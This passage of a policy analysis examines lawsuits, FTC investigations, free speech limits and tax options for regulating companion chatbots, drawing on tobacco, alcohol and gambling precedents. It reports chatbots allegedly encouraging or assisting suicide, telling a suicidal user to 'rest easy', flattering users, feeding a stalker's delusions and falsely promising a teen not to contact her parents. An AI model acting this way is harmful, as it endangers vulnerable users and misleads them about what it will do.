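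Plaintiffs can base a claim on a chatbot's features rather than on particular sentences it produced. The California plaintiffs blame ChatGPT's human-like manner, its sycophancy, its tendency to prolong conversations and its memory of intimate details. An expert could test the effect of memory by running the same conversation a thousand times with it on and a thousand times with it off. If the model encouraged self-harm in 80 of the first thousand runs and 10 of the second, a jury would have good evidence that memory made this more likely, without knowing how the model works inside. The expert would need the version that the user talked to, so courts should order companies to preserve old models.

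The Raines also point to a possible safer design that OpenAI already had. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they say the company blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. Ending a conversation with a suicidal teenager may also be dangerous, so a better comparison would be a version that refused only to discuss methods of self-harm.

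Rose Cipollone's family could sue a tobacco company for failing to warn her, but only over the years before Congress required warnings on cigarettes. Congress has required no warning on chatbots, so OpenAI can't use such a requirement as a defence. It can argue instead that a warning would have made no difference, since plaintiffs must show that it would have. Ibrahim and colleagues found that telling people a chatbot might wrongly agree with them barely changed its influence. A claim that OpenAI should have warned parents looks stronger, since a parent who knew the risk could have stopped a child from using ChatGPT.

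Negligence depends on what the company knew and did. A chatbot company is more exposed to negligence claims than a cigarette company because its software processes what each user writes. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim of "negligent undertaking", or taking on a task that protects people and then doing it carelessly. A company that scans messages for suicidal intent and ignores the results may be liable for this. Perversely, a company that never scanned would be harder to sue on this ground, but laws that require crisis protocols remove that advantage.

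Courts are more reluctant to impose a duty to protect strangers. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the victim. The Tumbler Ridge families want courts to impose a similar duty on OpenAI, though it is not a therapist and has over a billion users. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The argument that it could not have known is weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because OpenAI had flagged the killer's messages and banned her account.

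In four of the California suits, the plaintiffs also try to prove negligence by showing that OpenAI broke the state's law against deliberately helping someone kill themselves. Proving intent is a problem for them, because a jury would have to find that OpenAI acted deliberately even though its employees never saw the conversation.

Consumer deception is the easiest claim for a state to prove, because the state usually doesn't have to show that the deception injured anyone. The eight states object, among other things, to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI gave its app. An age rating is specific enough for a court to compare with the company's own tests, which makes it easier to prove false than a general promise that safety matters. A chatbot can also make misleading statements, as when ChatGPT wrongly assured a supposed teenager that it wouldn't contact her parents. Courts will have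 to decide whether such statements count as the company's own claims.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability lets an injured person win without proving the maker was careless. It developed for physical goods such as cars, and courts generally don't apply it to services. In the Garcia case, Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its court filings.

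Courts have disagreed about whether social media is a product or a service. In 2023 a California judge held that Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state examined each feature separately. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that in the first case against Meta and YouTube to reach a verdict, the court refused to extend product liability to the platforms. The plaintiff, a young woman, still won because the jury found the companies negligent.

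That verdict suggests National Law Review overstates the point in saying that OpenAI's wording will be "dispositive" if a court accepts it. The design defect claim would probably fail, but the negligence and deception claims would survive. Plaintiffs would then have to prove carelessness, which would make the companies' internal documents more important.

The feature-by-feature approach makes the most sense for chatbots because every user gets the same memory system and the same trained tendency to agree, much as every buyer of a car model gets the same brakes. From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised product liability directive treats software as a product and covers medically recognised damage to psychological health.

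### Does Section 230 cover a chatbot's own words?

Section 230 shields social media companies because it bars treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". It doesn't protect anyone who is even partly responsible for creating the information.

ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own model. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that Section 230 doesn't apply "because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT output". A newspaper columnist who learned to write by reading other people and who answers readers' letters is still the author of the column. The same reasoning applies if a company objects that its model learned from other people's text and responds to the user's prompt.

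Section 230 might still cover some of what appears in a chatbot. A search assistant that quotes a web page word for word is passing on someone else's information. Character.AI is harder to classify, because users write the descriptions of many of its characters and the model writes the dialogue. Courts have already split over the related question of whether Section 230 protects the algorithms that choose which posts people see. The law firm Quinn Emanuel contrasts a 2024 federal ruling against TikTok with a 2025 New York ruling in Meta's favour. Section 230 is less likely to protect text that a model composes than a feed of other people's posts, so the plaintiffs have the better argument.

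### Does a suicide break the chain of causation?

A plaintiff has to prove both factual and legal causation. For factual causation in California, a company's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, and it normally wasn't if the same harm would have happened anyway. Legal causation concerns whether the company should answer for what followed. Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own free act, which ended anyone else's responsibility. They made exceptions where the defendant had caused a mental state in which the person couldn't resist the impulse, or had a special duty to protect the person, as a hospital does.

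Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old Californian, killed himself after receiving counselling from pastors at his church. His parents argued that the pastors should have sent him to a psychiatrist, but in 1988 the state's Supreme Court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no such duty. OpenAI could argue that it had no such duty either, since it has never offered ChatGPT as a therapist. But ChatGPT is a commercial product, unlike the pastors' counselling, and the Raines allege that it actively helped their son kill himself, which is worse than failing to refer him.

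Many courts now ask whether the suicide was foreseeable. OpenAI will find it hard to argue that such a death was too remote to expect, given its own estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. But foreseeing that some users will be suicidal doesn't make the company the cause of their deaths.

The misuse defence has the same weakness, because a seller is generally expected to guard against misuse it can foresee. Teenagers predictably break terms of service and claim their questions are for a story. Misuse could still reduce the damages. If a jury valued a family's losses at $10 million and found the user 60% to blame, the company might pay $4 million.

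### What a transcript can prove

Tobacco plaintiffs could use population statistics to prove causation. If smoking makes lung cancer nine times as likely, about eight of every nine smokers with the disease would not have developed it if they hadn't smoked. The chance that smoking caused a given smoker's cancer is about 89%, and a civil court requires only more than 50%. This argument works only if the exposure more than doubles the risk, and nobody has measured how much chatbots raise the risk of suicide, if they raise it at all.

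Unlike smokers who sued tobacco companies, chatbot plaintiffs have a dated record of what the product did to one person. According to one complaint, when Zane Shamblin indicated at about 4 a.m. that it was time to end his life, ChatGPT told him to "rest easy". A transcript like this can show what the user disclosed, how the chatbot replied and whether it offered help. Together with the company's logs, it can show whether a safeguard had detected the danger. With such evidence, the company can't plausibly claim that the user had shown no sign of trouble.

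A transcript can't show whether a user who died would have lived without the chatbot. It also leaves out arguments at home, drug use and anything the person told a friend. Legal complaints quote the worst passages from what may be thousands of pages, and a reply can look very different if the user had earlier asked the chatbot to play a character. Lawyers on both sides should work from the full transcript, medical records and witness accounts.

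A transcript also doesn't show why the chatbot replied as it did or whether the company knew that it might. Plaintiffs need internal documents to show that, like the tobacco memos. The state complaints already rely on whistleblowers who say that OpenAI rushed out its models with too little safety testing. Lawyers will learn much more if the cases reach discovery, when a company must hand over test results and internal messages.

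### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, how they make money from engagement, and what they tell parents. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone. Such studies can take years; the FTC sent similar orders to social media companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

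The FTC's 2026 demands are part of an investigation of possible violations, which is more serious for the companies. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received such demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. The investigation covers much more than mental health, and a subpoena isn't a finding that anyone broke the law.

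In most cases the FTC can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. Instead, it usually negotiates an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek a penalty for each later breach. Its main advantage over a private plaintiff is that it can demand documents before suing, and its main advantage over a state is that one order covers the whole country.

### What the suits have changed, and what they do badly

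Companies have changed their products without waiting for a verdict. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, including access to emergency services, and it introduced parental controls a month later. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations after the families of several teenagers sued. Both companies also faced bad publicity and new legislative proposals in those months, so the lawsuits don't fully explain the changes. But many of the details behind the publicity came from the complaints, and California named its new chatbot law after Adam Raine.

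Courts are slow when the facts are in dispute. It took more than eleven months from the Raines' first filing to settle which lawyers would lead the combined cases. By the time a jury hears about the version of ChatGPT that Adam used, OpenAI will have replaced it several times. Courts can act quickly, though, when the danger is specific. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he would use it to plan threats. Within about a week, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a further hearing (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). This remedy worked quickly because it concerned a single account, whereas a court could not get ChatGPT redesigned in a week.

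Separate courts may also rule differently on the same questions. Nine states are bringing similar claims against OpenAI in nine courts, which could disagree about Section 230 or about what counts as deception. Even a single event can lead to cases in separate courts. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and his estate's suit over the suicide is in federal court while a state court hears the case over the killing. In April, a federal judge refused to pause the federal suit in favor of the state case (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). Combining cases, as California has done, makes rulings more consistent but delays the families who were ready first. OpenAI says it wants policies covering "the entire AI industry", which suits against one company can't provide.

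Lawsuits are least effective against harms that are small and widespread. Suppose a chatbot leaves 10 million people slightly lonelier, and each would have paid $20 to avoid it. The total harm is $200 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $20. Some courts also refuse to compensate psychological harm alone. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that a federal court in New York dismissed a gambler's addiction claims against DraftKings because state law required a physical injury. A claim over emotional dependence on a chatbot would fail the same test. A state can seek penalties without proving individual injuries, but only if the company deceived people or treated them unfairly, and a company whose chatbot openly offers affection may have done neither.

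Liability can also give companies the wrong incentive. A family can build a case much more easily on a terrible sentence the chatbot wrote than on a question it never asked. A company that mainly fears lawsuits will therefore train its chatbot to avoid saying anything that could be quoted in court, perhaps by repeating a standard message and ending the subject. Most current models are already far better at avoiding harmful replies than at calming people down. Legislators could reduce this danger by setting a standard for good crisis responses and letting companies that can show they meet it cite this as evidence of reasonable care.

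## Free speech law as a limit on regulation

An American state can order every bar to close at 2 a.m. If it ordered every chatbot to shut down at 2 a.m., the companies would sue under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, and they might win. A state needs only a plausible reason to restrict conduct such as selling whisky, but it usually needs evidence to restrict speech, and a conversation with a chatbot may count as speech.

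Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, cites Rubin v. Coors, a 1995 case in which the Supreme Court treated the information on a beer label as speech. The Court struck down a federal ban on printing a beer's alcohol content on its label, though the government could have limited the alcohol content itself. It is hard to regulate a chatbot without regulating speech, because the product consists of words.

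Courts apply stricter tests the more a rule controls what people say. Strict scrutiny usually applies to rules about the content of speech. It requires a state to have a compelling reason and to restrict as little speech as possible, and few laws pass it. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important aim and a rule that doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. Rules about what sellers say have their own tests, which are usually easier to pass.

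### Making a company state a fact

Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but he didn't mention that they might owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court let Ohio require such advertisements to disclose that. Under the Zauderer test, a state must show that a required statement is factual and uncontroversial, serves a legitimate aim such as preventing deception, and isn't too burdensome. The statement's size can count against it. In 2019 an appeals court blocked a San Francisco health warning that had to fill 20% of each soft-drink advertisement.

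A required notice that a chatbot is an AI should easily survive a free speech challenge. New York's reminder that the chatbot can't feel "human emotion" is slightly more vulnerable, since some researchers think whether machines can have feelings is an open question, but the word "human" makes the statement hard to dispute.

Courts have disagreed about graphic cigarette warnings. In 2012 an appeals court in Washington, D.C., threw out the Food and Drug Administration's first set, which included a man smoking through a hole in his throat. The judges thought the pictures were meant more to shock people than to inform them, and the agency itself had estimated that they would have almost no effect on smoking. In March 2024 the Fifth Circuit appeals court upheld a newer set under Zauderer. A Texas judge put the newer warnings on hold in January 2025, but on the separate ground that the agency had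 probably gone beyond what Congress authorised.

The Fifth Circuit upheld the pictorial cigarette warnings and, in the same month, blocked a Texas rule requiring pornography sites to warn about addiction and harm to the brain. The science behind the Texas warnings was disputed, while hardly anyone disputes that smoking causes disease.

Social media warnings are closer to the pornography warnings. Colorado is telling a federal appeals court that its law requires only "factual, research-based information" (MediaPost, *Colorado Battles Tech Group Over Media Warnings*, 2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology and other groups call the message "neither factual nor uncontroversial" (MediaPost, *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law*, 2026). Minnesota's law has been on hold since the day it was due to take effect (Hoggard, *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*,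 2026), and California's law faces a lawsuit (Bilyk, *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*, 2026).

Calvert (2026), in *The Right Not to Speak*, argues that these laws probably make companies express the state's opinions. California can partly answer this objection because its label accurately reports what the Surgeon General has said about social media. But if accurate reporting were enough, a state could make any warning count as factual by having an official say it first.

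A label saying that chatbots cause depression would therefore probably fail a free speech challenge. A warning that a chatbot may agree with users when they are wrong is much better supported by evidence.

Compulsory reports raise a similar problem. X Corp. v. Bonta concerned California's requirement that social media companies explain how they handle categories such as hate speech. The trial judge applied Zauderer even though the reports "are not advertisements", according to the opinion on FindLaw. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, disagreed in 2024. In another case that year, it blocked a California rule requiring websites to assess how their services might expose children to harmful content. California's new chatbot law also requires assessments of risks to children. The state can argue that a chatbot company would be testing its own product rather than judging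 other people's posts. That is a real difference, but no court has yet ruled on it.

### Restricting advertisements

The test for restrictions on advertising comes from Central Hudson (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use electricity. A state can freely ban advertisements that mislead or that promote something illegal. To restrict other advertisements, it must have a substantial aim, show that the restriction directly advances that aim, and avoid restricting much more than it needs to.

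Massachusetts failed on the last point in Lorillard v. Reilly (2001). It had banned outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. The Court accepted that advertising encourages children to use tobacco, but the ban covered about 90% of the land in three of the state's largest cities, and companies have a right to address adults. The Court struck down the cigarette part of the ban for a different reason, which was that it conflicted with a federal law. It let Massachusetts require shops to keep tobacco behind the counter, because that rule regulated sales rather than speech.

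A ban on subway posters for AI companions would probably fail for the same reason as the Massachusetts ban, since most passengers are adults. A rule against aiming such advertisements at accounts the company knows belong to minors would be legally safer. A rule against showing advertisements to someone who is talking about suicide would also be safer, because it covers so few conversations.

### Age checks and children's accounts

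In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes websites check users' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Because minors have no right to see that material, though adults do, the Court treated the burden on adults as a side effect of enforcing a valid limit on minors' access, and applied intermediate scrutiny.

*Paxton* supports age checks for sexual role play. It gives less support to a law that requires them before anyone can ask about chemistry or grief, because minors have a right to discuss those subjects. New York's law makes its age checks easier to defend by requiring companies to offer at least one method that doesn't rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company (New York State Senate, *S. 9051--B*, 2026).

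Courts are split on how far Paxton extends to social media. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit ruled for an Ohio law restricting minors' accounts. Masnick and Gellis (2026) call the ruling a "moral panic" and attribute it to Paxton. The industry group NetChoice is preparing to take the case to the Supreme Court (MediaPost, *NetChoice To SCOTUS*, 2026). Also in June, a judge in Nebraska blocked the state's age checks and parental consent rule but let the state require a dashboard for parents (MediaPost, *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*, 2026).

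In July the Supreme Court let Texas enforce a law that makes app stores verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads most apps. NPR's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026) notes that the order was unsigned and unexplained, so it gives little indication of whether the law will survive.

Georgia won in October because NetChoice made a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a law as a whole, rather than challenging the law as it applied to a particular company's product. A facial challenge requires proof that a substantial number of the law's uses are unconstitutional compared with its legitimate ones. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) quotes the court's complaint that NetChoice hadn't even provided a full list of its members that the law covers. The court also rejected a Section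 230 objection to Georgia's limits on using children's personal data for advertising, because the limits concern what the platforms themselves do.

This makes broad chatbot laws harder to strike down as a whole. New York's law covers encouragement of self-harm as well as flattery, so a challenger would have to weigh its many applications against each other. The law also provides that if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives. OpenAI could still challenge the flattery rule as it applies to ChatGPT.

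### Time limits and feeds

Virginia's law set a default limit of one hour a day on social media for under-16s. A federal judge temporarily blocked it on 27 February 2026, less than two months after it took effect, because NetChoice was likely to win its First Amendment challenge (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). The ruling suggests that California's daily limit on chatbots could also be blocked, since it too is a default that a parent can change.

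Limits on feeds have held up better in court. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025) left most of California's restrictions on personalised feeds for minors in place, but blocked a rule on hiding "like" counts. Again, NetChoice hadn't gathered enough evidence about how the feeds worked to defeat the restrictions as a whole. From January 2027, the restrictions will apply to any user a platform can't reasonably determine to be an adult, according to Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*. By contrast, five of the six provisions NetChoice challenged in California's broader code for designing websites for children were still blocked after a Ninth Circuit ruling in March 2026, by NetChoice's own count.

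States can use settlements to obtain limits that courts might strike down if a statute imposed them. Meta agreed to a two-hour daily limit for teenagers a few months after a judge blocked Virginia's one-hour limit, and no court had to decide whether a state could have imposed the two-hour limit by law. EFF objects that Meta also gave up free speech defences it could have used if an attorney general disputes its decisions about which posts teenagers may see. The states suing OpenAI could obtain limits on chatbot flattery in the same way. However, the teenagers whose access is at stake have no say in such settlements.

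### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Character.AI argued in the Garcia case that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's replies. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". She thought the company hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that an algorithm's choices always express a human's views. The case settled, so no higher court will review the ruling.

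Salib (2024) argues that AI output isn't protected speech and worries that protecting it would block safety laws. In Stanford Law School's *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI*, one speaker also fears that even labelling rules would face strict scrutiny if courts treated models as speakers. The basic difficulty with treating AI output as speech is that nobody decided to say the particular sentence a user reads.

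Companies can reply that they choose how a model behaves, much as an editor chooses what kind of magazine to publish. But a company that claims its model's answers as its own expression will find it harder to deny responsibility for them in a lawsuit, or to argue that Section 230 protects it because the answers came from someone else.

One argument for protecting AI output rests on the rights of listeners, so it doesn't depend on whether AI counts as a speaker. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, points out that a restriction on AI can raise free speech problems if it affects human listeners and readers, even though AI isn't human. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* also argues that the public has a right to receive AI output. FIRE, a free speech group, criticised a New York bill that would penalise "misleading" replies, and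 argued that a user's prompt is protected communication too. For example, a state that banned chatbots from discussing abortion would restrict what people can learn.

AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* compares chatbots to violent video games, which the Supreme Court protected in Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011) even though players help determine what happens on screen. The comparison is good, but people wrote the characters' lines in those games. The America First Policy Institute, which doubts that chatbots deserve this protection, objects that no bookshop encourages a child to fall in love with it and keep secrets from her parents. This objection gives a reason to regulate such behaviour, but it doesn't show that a chatbot's words aren't speech.

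The listeners' argument seems the strongest of these, and courts will probably use it to protect most ordinary answers. Courts may rule on a case about images first. In July 2026 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block a Minnesota law against AI tools that undress people in photographs. Masnick and Gellis (2026) dislike the tools but think the law is too broad.

### A ban on flattering minors

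From January, New York will forbid chatbots to "engage in flattery or sycophancy" with minors. If a court treats the replies as the company's speech, it would probably strike the rule down. ChatGPT could tell a 14-year-old that her poem is dull but not that it is brilliant. Because the rule restricts speech based on the opinion expressed, the court would apply strict scrutiny. In Brown, California lost because its studies linked violent games to aggression but didn't show that the games caused it. New York's evidence is no better, since the main trial of warm chatbots tested adults and found that the chatbots increased attachment but had no detectable effect on mental health.

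The argument from listeners' rights is weaker against a rule on flattery than against a ban on discussing sex or politics. A girl who asks whether her poem is good presumably wants an honest answer, and flattery deprives her of one. But she may also want encouragement, and free speech law rarely lets the state decide which opinions are good for people to hear.

If a chatbot's output isn't speech at all, New York wins easily, because it needs only a plausible reason for regulating it. Few judges will want to rule that way, because the same reasoning would let a state forbid chatbots to criticise its governor, unless the users' right to listen prevented it.

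The last possibility is to regulate a chatbot's design rather than its content. New York calls flattery a "design feature", but an inspector would still have to read the replies to find a violation. A rule against training a chatbot on minors' approval ratings would be easier to defend, because it doesn't forbid any particular reply. A rule that a chatbot must give an essay about the same mark whether the user or a stranger wrote it would also be easier to defend, because the company could still make the chatbot as generous or as harsh as it liked. A company could still argue that the state was shaping its message, but a court would be more likely to apply intermediate scrutiny.

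### Which measures are most at risk

AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* points out that even if AI output in general is speech, the First Amendment doesn't protect defamation, true threats or obscenity. Courts have tested few of these measures on chatbots, so the ranking below is a judgement about likely rulings. It assumes that courts will protect most AI output.

| Measure | Legal risk | Main reason |
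|---|---|---|
| Ban on posing as a licensed therapist | Very low | States can ban false claims about a service |
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | Very low | The statement is factual and undisputed |
| Crisis protocol with a helpline number | Low | The message is factual and brief |
| Age checks for sexual role play | Low | Paxton allows them for material harmful to minors |
| No notifications or login rewards for minors | Fairly low | The rule applies whatever the chatbot says |
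| Limits on advertising to minors | Medium | The state must avoid blocking too many adults |
| Ban on encouraging suicide | Medium | Encouragement may be protected, unlike assistance |
| Age checks for every chatbot | Fairly high | Courts disagree, and adults lose anonymity |
| Daily time limits | High | A judge blocked Virginia's |
| Mental health warnings | High | The science is in dispute |
| Complete ban on AI therapy | High | Therapy by conversation may be speech |
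| Ban on flattery or personal opinions | Very high | The rule depends on the opinion expressed |

A court could strike down a ban on encouraging suicide on free speech grounds. William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse, posed online as a suicidal woman and urged people to kill themselves. Ruling on his case in 2014, Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on encouraging suicide but kept its ban on assisting it, which can cover giving instructions. A chatbot law should therefore cover instructions separately from encouragement, so that the rule on instructions remains in force if a court rejects the rest. A court might also be more lenient towards a law that protects only minors.

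In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit ruled against two local bans in Florida on conversion therapy for minors, because the therapy consisted of talking. Illinois's ban on AI therapy could face the same objection, though a state can argue that it has always required therapists to hold a licence.

### Europe, Britain and Australia

Governments elsewhere have more freedom to regulate. The European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but explicitly allows proportionate restrictions to protect health, and judges usually let governments restrict commercial speech more than other speech. In May 2016 the EU's top court upheld combined picture and text warnings covering 65% of the front and back of cigarette packets, and the High Court in London upheld plain packaging. British courts can declare that an Act of Parliament violates human rights, but they can't strike it down.

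Australia's constitution does not protect free speech in general, only an implied freedom of political communication. When tobacco companies challenged plain packaging in the High Court in 2012, they relied mainly on property rights and lost. Reddit's challenge to the ban on social media accounts for under-16s relies on the implied freedom, because teenagers discuss politics on social media. A ban on chatbots flattering children would hardly affect political communication.

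A mental health warning or a time limit for chatbots would therefore be much more likely to survive a legal challenge in these places than in the United States. The main constraint would be proportionality. A European government could probably justify switching off a companion chatbot's romantic features for minors, but it would need much better evidence to keep adults from using companion chatbots at all.

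### The federal attempt to override state laws

Congress can still override a state law that survives a First Amendment challenge, which lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republicans tried again to pre-empt state AI laws that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

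President Trump's December 2025 order told the Justice Department to set up a team to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. The order's exception for child safety applies to the federal law it proposed, and doesn't expressly stop the Justice Department from suing. But an order can't cancel a state law by itself. The privacy group EPIC has contested every similar federal move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

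In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the draft covers laws on AI development. It might therefore override California's requirement to assess a model before release but leave in place a rule about what a chatbot tells a child.

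Congress has not passed a law of this kind, so the state chatbot laws stand. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to outlast the Democrats' midterm victory but thinks a federal standard could follow. Whether that standard stopped states from going further would matter more than how strong it was. In 1969 Congress slightly strengthened the warning on cigarette packets and barred states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds. Massachusetts later lost its limits on cigarette billboards because of that law. A weak federal chatbot law with a similar clause could override the stronger rules in California and New York.

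## Taxes, profits, benefits and substitutes

Taxes are among the best-supported ways to reduce smoking and drinking, and they work because people pay for each pack or bottle. Most people pay nothing for a conversation with a chatbot, and the rest usually pay a flat monthly fee. This makes it hard to reduce chatbot use through taxes and changes which users a company profits from.

### How price affects smoking and drinking

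Economists measure how price affects demand with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price rises by 1%. An elasticity of −0.5 means that a 10% price rise cuts purchases by about 5%. *The relationship between the price and demand of alcohol, tobacco, unhealthy food* (Burton, Sharpe and colleagues, 2024) brought together 50 earlier reviews. Across these reviews, a 10% price rise was associated with a median fall in demand of 5.4% for tobacco and 1.4% for alcohol.

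The alcohol figure is probably too low. One of the reviews behind it, *Reducing alcohol use through alcohol control policies in the general population*, found that doubling the tax on alcohol cut drinking by 10.8%. Burton and colleagues treated this as the effect of doubling the price. If tax makes up a third of the price and sellers pass on the whole increase, doubling the tax raises the price by only a third. A 10% price rise would then cut drinking by about 3.2%.

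The tobacco figure may be slightly high for cigarettes, because it also includes estimates for cigars and hand-rolled tobacco, whose buyers seem to respond more to price. It is still good enough for an example. Suppose smokers in one state buy a million packs a month at $10 each, including $4 of tax, and the state raises the tax by $1.

- Packs sold after the increase: 1,000,000 × (1 − 0.054) = 946,000
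- Tax revenue before: 1,000,000 × $4 = $4 million
- Tax revenue after: 946,000 × $5 = $4.73 million

Higher tobacco taxes reduce smoking and raise revenue, which helps explain why governments like them. But revenue rises only if smokers respond weakly to price. *Reducing tobacco supplier profits and pricing power* modelled a tax increase in England and found that the government would lose at least £1.1 billion over five years under the tax authority's much higher estimates of how strongly smokers respond to price.

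Burton and colleagues found little research on how the heaviest consumers, the group that matters most, respond to price. But *The IARC Perspective on the Effects of Alcohol Policies* reports that after Illinois raised its alcohol taxes in 2009, heavy-drinking households there cut their purchases by 6.4% compared with other states.

Gambling is more complicated, because the price of a bet is the share of the stake that the operator keeps. Burton and colleagues cite British price elasticities of −1.5 for online gaming and −0.5 for betting pools. If operators responded to a tax by raising their share by a tenth, online players would stake 15% less and lose about 6.5% less money (1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935). Pool bettors would stake 5% less but lose 4.5% more (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045). A tax can therefore increase gamblers' losses if they don't respond much to the price.

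### Scotland's minimum price for alcohol

Since May 2018, Scottish shops and bars have had to charge at least 50p per unit (8 grams) of alcohol. *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations* (Wyper, Mackay and colleagues, 2023) compared Scotland with England before the change and for 32 months afterwards. It estimated that the policy cut deaths caused wholly by alcohol by 13.4%, or about 156 a year. Hospital admissions fell by 4.1%, which could be due to chance.

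Alcohol sales fell by only 3% under the 50p minimum unit price. The policy could still save many lives because it mainly raised the price of cheap, strong drinks, which heavy drinkers buy more of. Holmes, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Public health impacts of increasing the minimum unit price for alcohol*, estimate that under the 50p minimum, people drinking at harmful levels bought 58% of their alcohol for less than 60p a unit, compared with 28% for moderate drinkers. But the policy did not help everyone, and admissions for alcohol dependence rose by 7.2%.

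Inflation erodes a fixed minimum price, so Scotland raised its own to 65p in September 2024. Wales did the same in October 2026, according to the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *October 2026* (2026). Holmes and colleagues used a model to predict that the Scottish increase will reduce drinking by 12%.

Alcohol-specific deaths in Scotland fell by 3% to 1,152 in 2025, the first full year of the 65p minimum price (National Records of Scotland, *Alcohol-specific deaths fall 3%*, 2026). In England, which has no minimum price, they rose to 7,776 (Institute of Alcohol Studies, *Alcohol-specific deaths rise in England in 2025*, 2026). We would expect this difference if the higher minimum worked, but one year of figures can't show that it did.

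### What a government could tax

A tax on chatbot subscriptions would raise the price of subscribing to ChatGPT, but subscribers would still pay nothing extra for another hour of use. Some subscribers would cancel, and many of them would probably switch to the free version, which shows advertisements.

A tax on each message would reduce use, but it would charge a pupil practising French at the same rate as someone talking to a companion chatbot until 4 a.m. It would also fall hardest on poor people. Tobacco taxes draw the same objection, but poorer smokers cut down more when prices rise and so gain more in health. Nobody has shown that using a chatbot less improves health. A message tax might also be unconstitutional in the United States, where the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink in 1983.

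Virtual gifts and paid messages in companion apps are better candidates for a tax, because users buy them by the unit, like drinks. But the most attached users may be like the pool bettors and pay more, which a spending cap would prevent.

A government could also tax chatbot companies to pay for help rather than to reduce use. Since April 2025, British gambling companies have had to pay a levy of up to 1.1% of what they win from customers, which funds research, prevention and treatment. A similar levy on chatbot companies could help fund the crisis helplines their products refer people to.

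### How much revenue comes from people with a disorder

Adams and Gregan (2024), in *Moral jeopardy, conflicts of interest and the integrity of public health research*, argue that addicted customers increase an industry's profits and give it a strong reason to oppose any law that would reduce consumption. In Connecticut, the 1.8% of adults with gambling problems provided 21.5% of the revenue from legal gambling, according to Volberg (2024), in *2023 CT Problem Gambling Prevalence Survey*. They provided 12.4% of the revenue from lotteries and 51% of the revenue from sports betting.

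Some published figures are much higher because they include people who are only at risk of a problem. CT Mirror (2024) reports a Connecticut share of nearly 71% on that basis. The 90% figure in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Most casino revenue in Massachusetts comes from problem gamblers* (2024) also includes at-risk gamblers, although the headline refers only to problem gamblers.

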